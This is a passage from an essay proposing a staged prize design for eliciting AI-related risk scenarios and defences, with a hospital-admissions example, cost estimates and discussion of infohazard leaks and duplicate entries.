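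The centre's leaders decide hard cases, but they can ask for advice from a review board that includes outside experts. Esvelt thinks health agencies shouldn't review their own proposals for security risks or appoint and dismiss their own oversight boards. An AI developer that sponsors a prize has a similar conflict of interest when an entry reflects badly on its product.

RAND's leaders can also stop a project before it produces anything dangerous. A prize sponsor can't do that with a stranger who already has an idea, but it can ask for a short description before the stranger writes a long one.

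### A staged prize

The design below combines ideas from the contests, the biosecurity debate and RAND's framework. No sponsor described here has used all of it, and the amounts are invented.

| Stage | What the entrant provides | Who reads it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Up to 100 words naming only the type of harm and the missing defence | Two screeners | None |
| Full account | How the harm could happen and why current defences would fail | Three cleared readers | $5,000 if they accept it, $1,000 if not |
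| Defence | A countermeasure, or a test that shows who needs one | Anyone, if it is safe to publish | $45,000 |

Ninety per cent of the money is for the defence. Few people could sell a scenario to an attacker, so a prize mostly leads people to search for new ones, and under the net-gain condition the resulting fixes must justify the prize. A scenario's author may not know how to fix the danger, so the sponsor could let someone else build the defence and give the author $10,000 of the $45,000.

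Suppose the sponsor receives this abstract: "Many organizations that provide the same essential service depend on one AI model. The model fails for all of them at once, and they haven't rehearsed working without it." The abstract doesn't name the service, the model or the cause of the failure.

The two screeners assess the entry separately. They ask how much harm the scenario could do, whether the defence is missing and whether anyone could supply it. They can decline the entry, publish it as a general warning, refer it to a government or ask for a full account. Both have heard of the general problem, but neither knows of a test for it, so they ask the entrant for a full account.

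The entrant now writes the full account on the sponsor's secure system. The service is hospital admissions, and the paper backup would fail because most of the staff who knew how to use it have retired. A hospital manager, an AI engineer and a health regulator read the account. The engineer thinks a simultaneous failure is less likely than the entrant claims, because the model's developer updates it in one region at a time. The manager thinks the backup is even worse than the entrant describes. They disagree on the probability but agree that a test would be cheap and useful, so they accept the account and the entrant gets $5,000.

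The entrant then designs a two-hour drill with the manager's help, in which one department admits imaginary patients without the AI model. Four hospitals try the drill and three fail it. The sponsor pays the remaining $45,000, publishes the drill under the entrant's name and keeps the full account private. Any hospital can run the drill without reading the scenario, and the drill is just as useful for preparing for a power cut.

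### How the staged prize could fail

Vague abstracts are hard to disprove and take little effort to write with AI tools, so the abstract earns nothing by itself. A limit of three entries per person would also help.

A screener can also overrate a vague abstract by filling in the gaps. They may read "an essential service", think of a frightening example, and give the entrant credit for it. To guard against this, screeners could write down their guess at the scenario before the full account arrives. If the account contains only what they guessed, the entrant has added little.

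Screeners may not agree on what is too dangerous to pursue. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* notes that even senior biosecurity professionals have different thresholds, and that the most cautious reviewers have little time. Screening short abstracts first uses less of that time. If two screeners each spend five minutes on each of 300 abstracts, and three readers each spend an hour on each of 20 invited full accounts, the two stages take 50 and 60 hours. If three judges instead each spent half an hour on each of 300 three-page entries, they would need 450 hours.

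Duplicates are harder to recognize from abstracts because different scenarios can sound alike. The sponsor could invite entrants with similar abstracts to work together, as the AI Security Institute did, and split the award between them.

Duplicates also indicate how easily others could think of the same scenario. If 30 of 300 entrants describe it, and attackers think of it as often as entrants do, the chance that at least one of ten attackers would think of it is 65 per cent. If only one entrant describes it, the chance is about 3 per cent. The common scenario is therefore safer to publish, though the sponsor should allow for hints in its call for entries that may have prompted some of the duplicates.

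Judges might leak what they read. Instead of having three judges each read all 20 full accounts, the sponsor could divide the same work among 12 judges who read five each. The expected number of leaked accounts would stay about the same, because four times as many people could each leak a quarter as much. But no single judge could leak all 20 accounts or rank the whole set for an attacker. Esvelt suggested something similar for a database of dangerous DNA sequences, in which the public would propose entries and no expert would know what the others had added.

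Choosing too few readers is also risky, as the botulinum case showed. National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* reports that when a US advisory board objected to publishing bird flu research, the journal *Science* wanted a written plan for giving any omitted details to responsible scientists who asked for them. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that the same idea can carry very different risks with different audiences, so the sponsor should choose readers based on what they can check or fix. It should be careful about sending full accounts to a government, since one of RAND's experts warned that information is very difficult to control once a government has it.

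The hardest problem is that entrants can publish ideas that don't win. josephtlucas (2023) posted a full entry, *OpenAI Preparedness Challenge*, that isn't among the nine OpenAI listed. Another entrant, oscaem, put a proof of concept in a public code repository, *preparedness-challenge*. Neither broke a promise, and OpenAI had said it would publish entries itself. A staged prize rejects most entrants before they write anything detailed, and the $1,000 for an unsuccessful full account could be conditional on an agreed embargo.

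An entrant rejected at the abstract stage still has the idea and has no obligation to the sponsor. If the sponsor says the idea is too dangerous to pursue, it confirms that the idea is valuable. If it sends everyone the same rejection, someone with a dangerous idea may conclude that it is harmless and post it online. The sponsor could ask all rejected entrants to get in touch before publishing and name a contact who will reply, but some will publish anyway. For subjects where a good entry would probably describe a threat with no defence, such as new biological weapons, it is safer not to hold a public contest.
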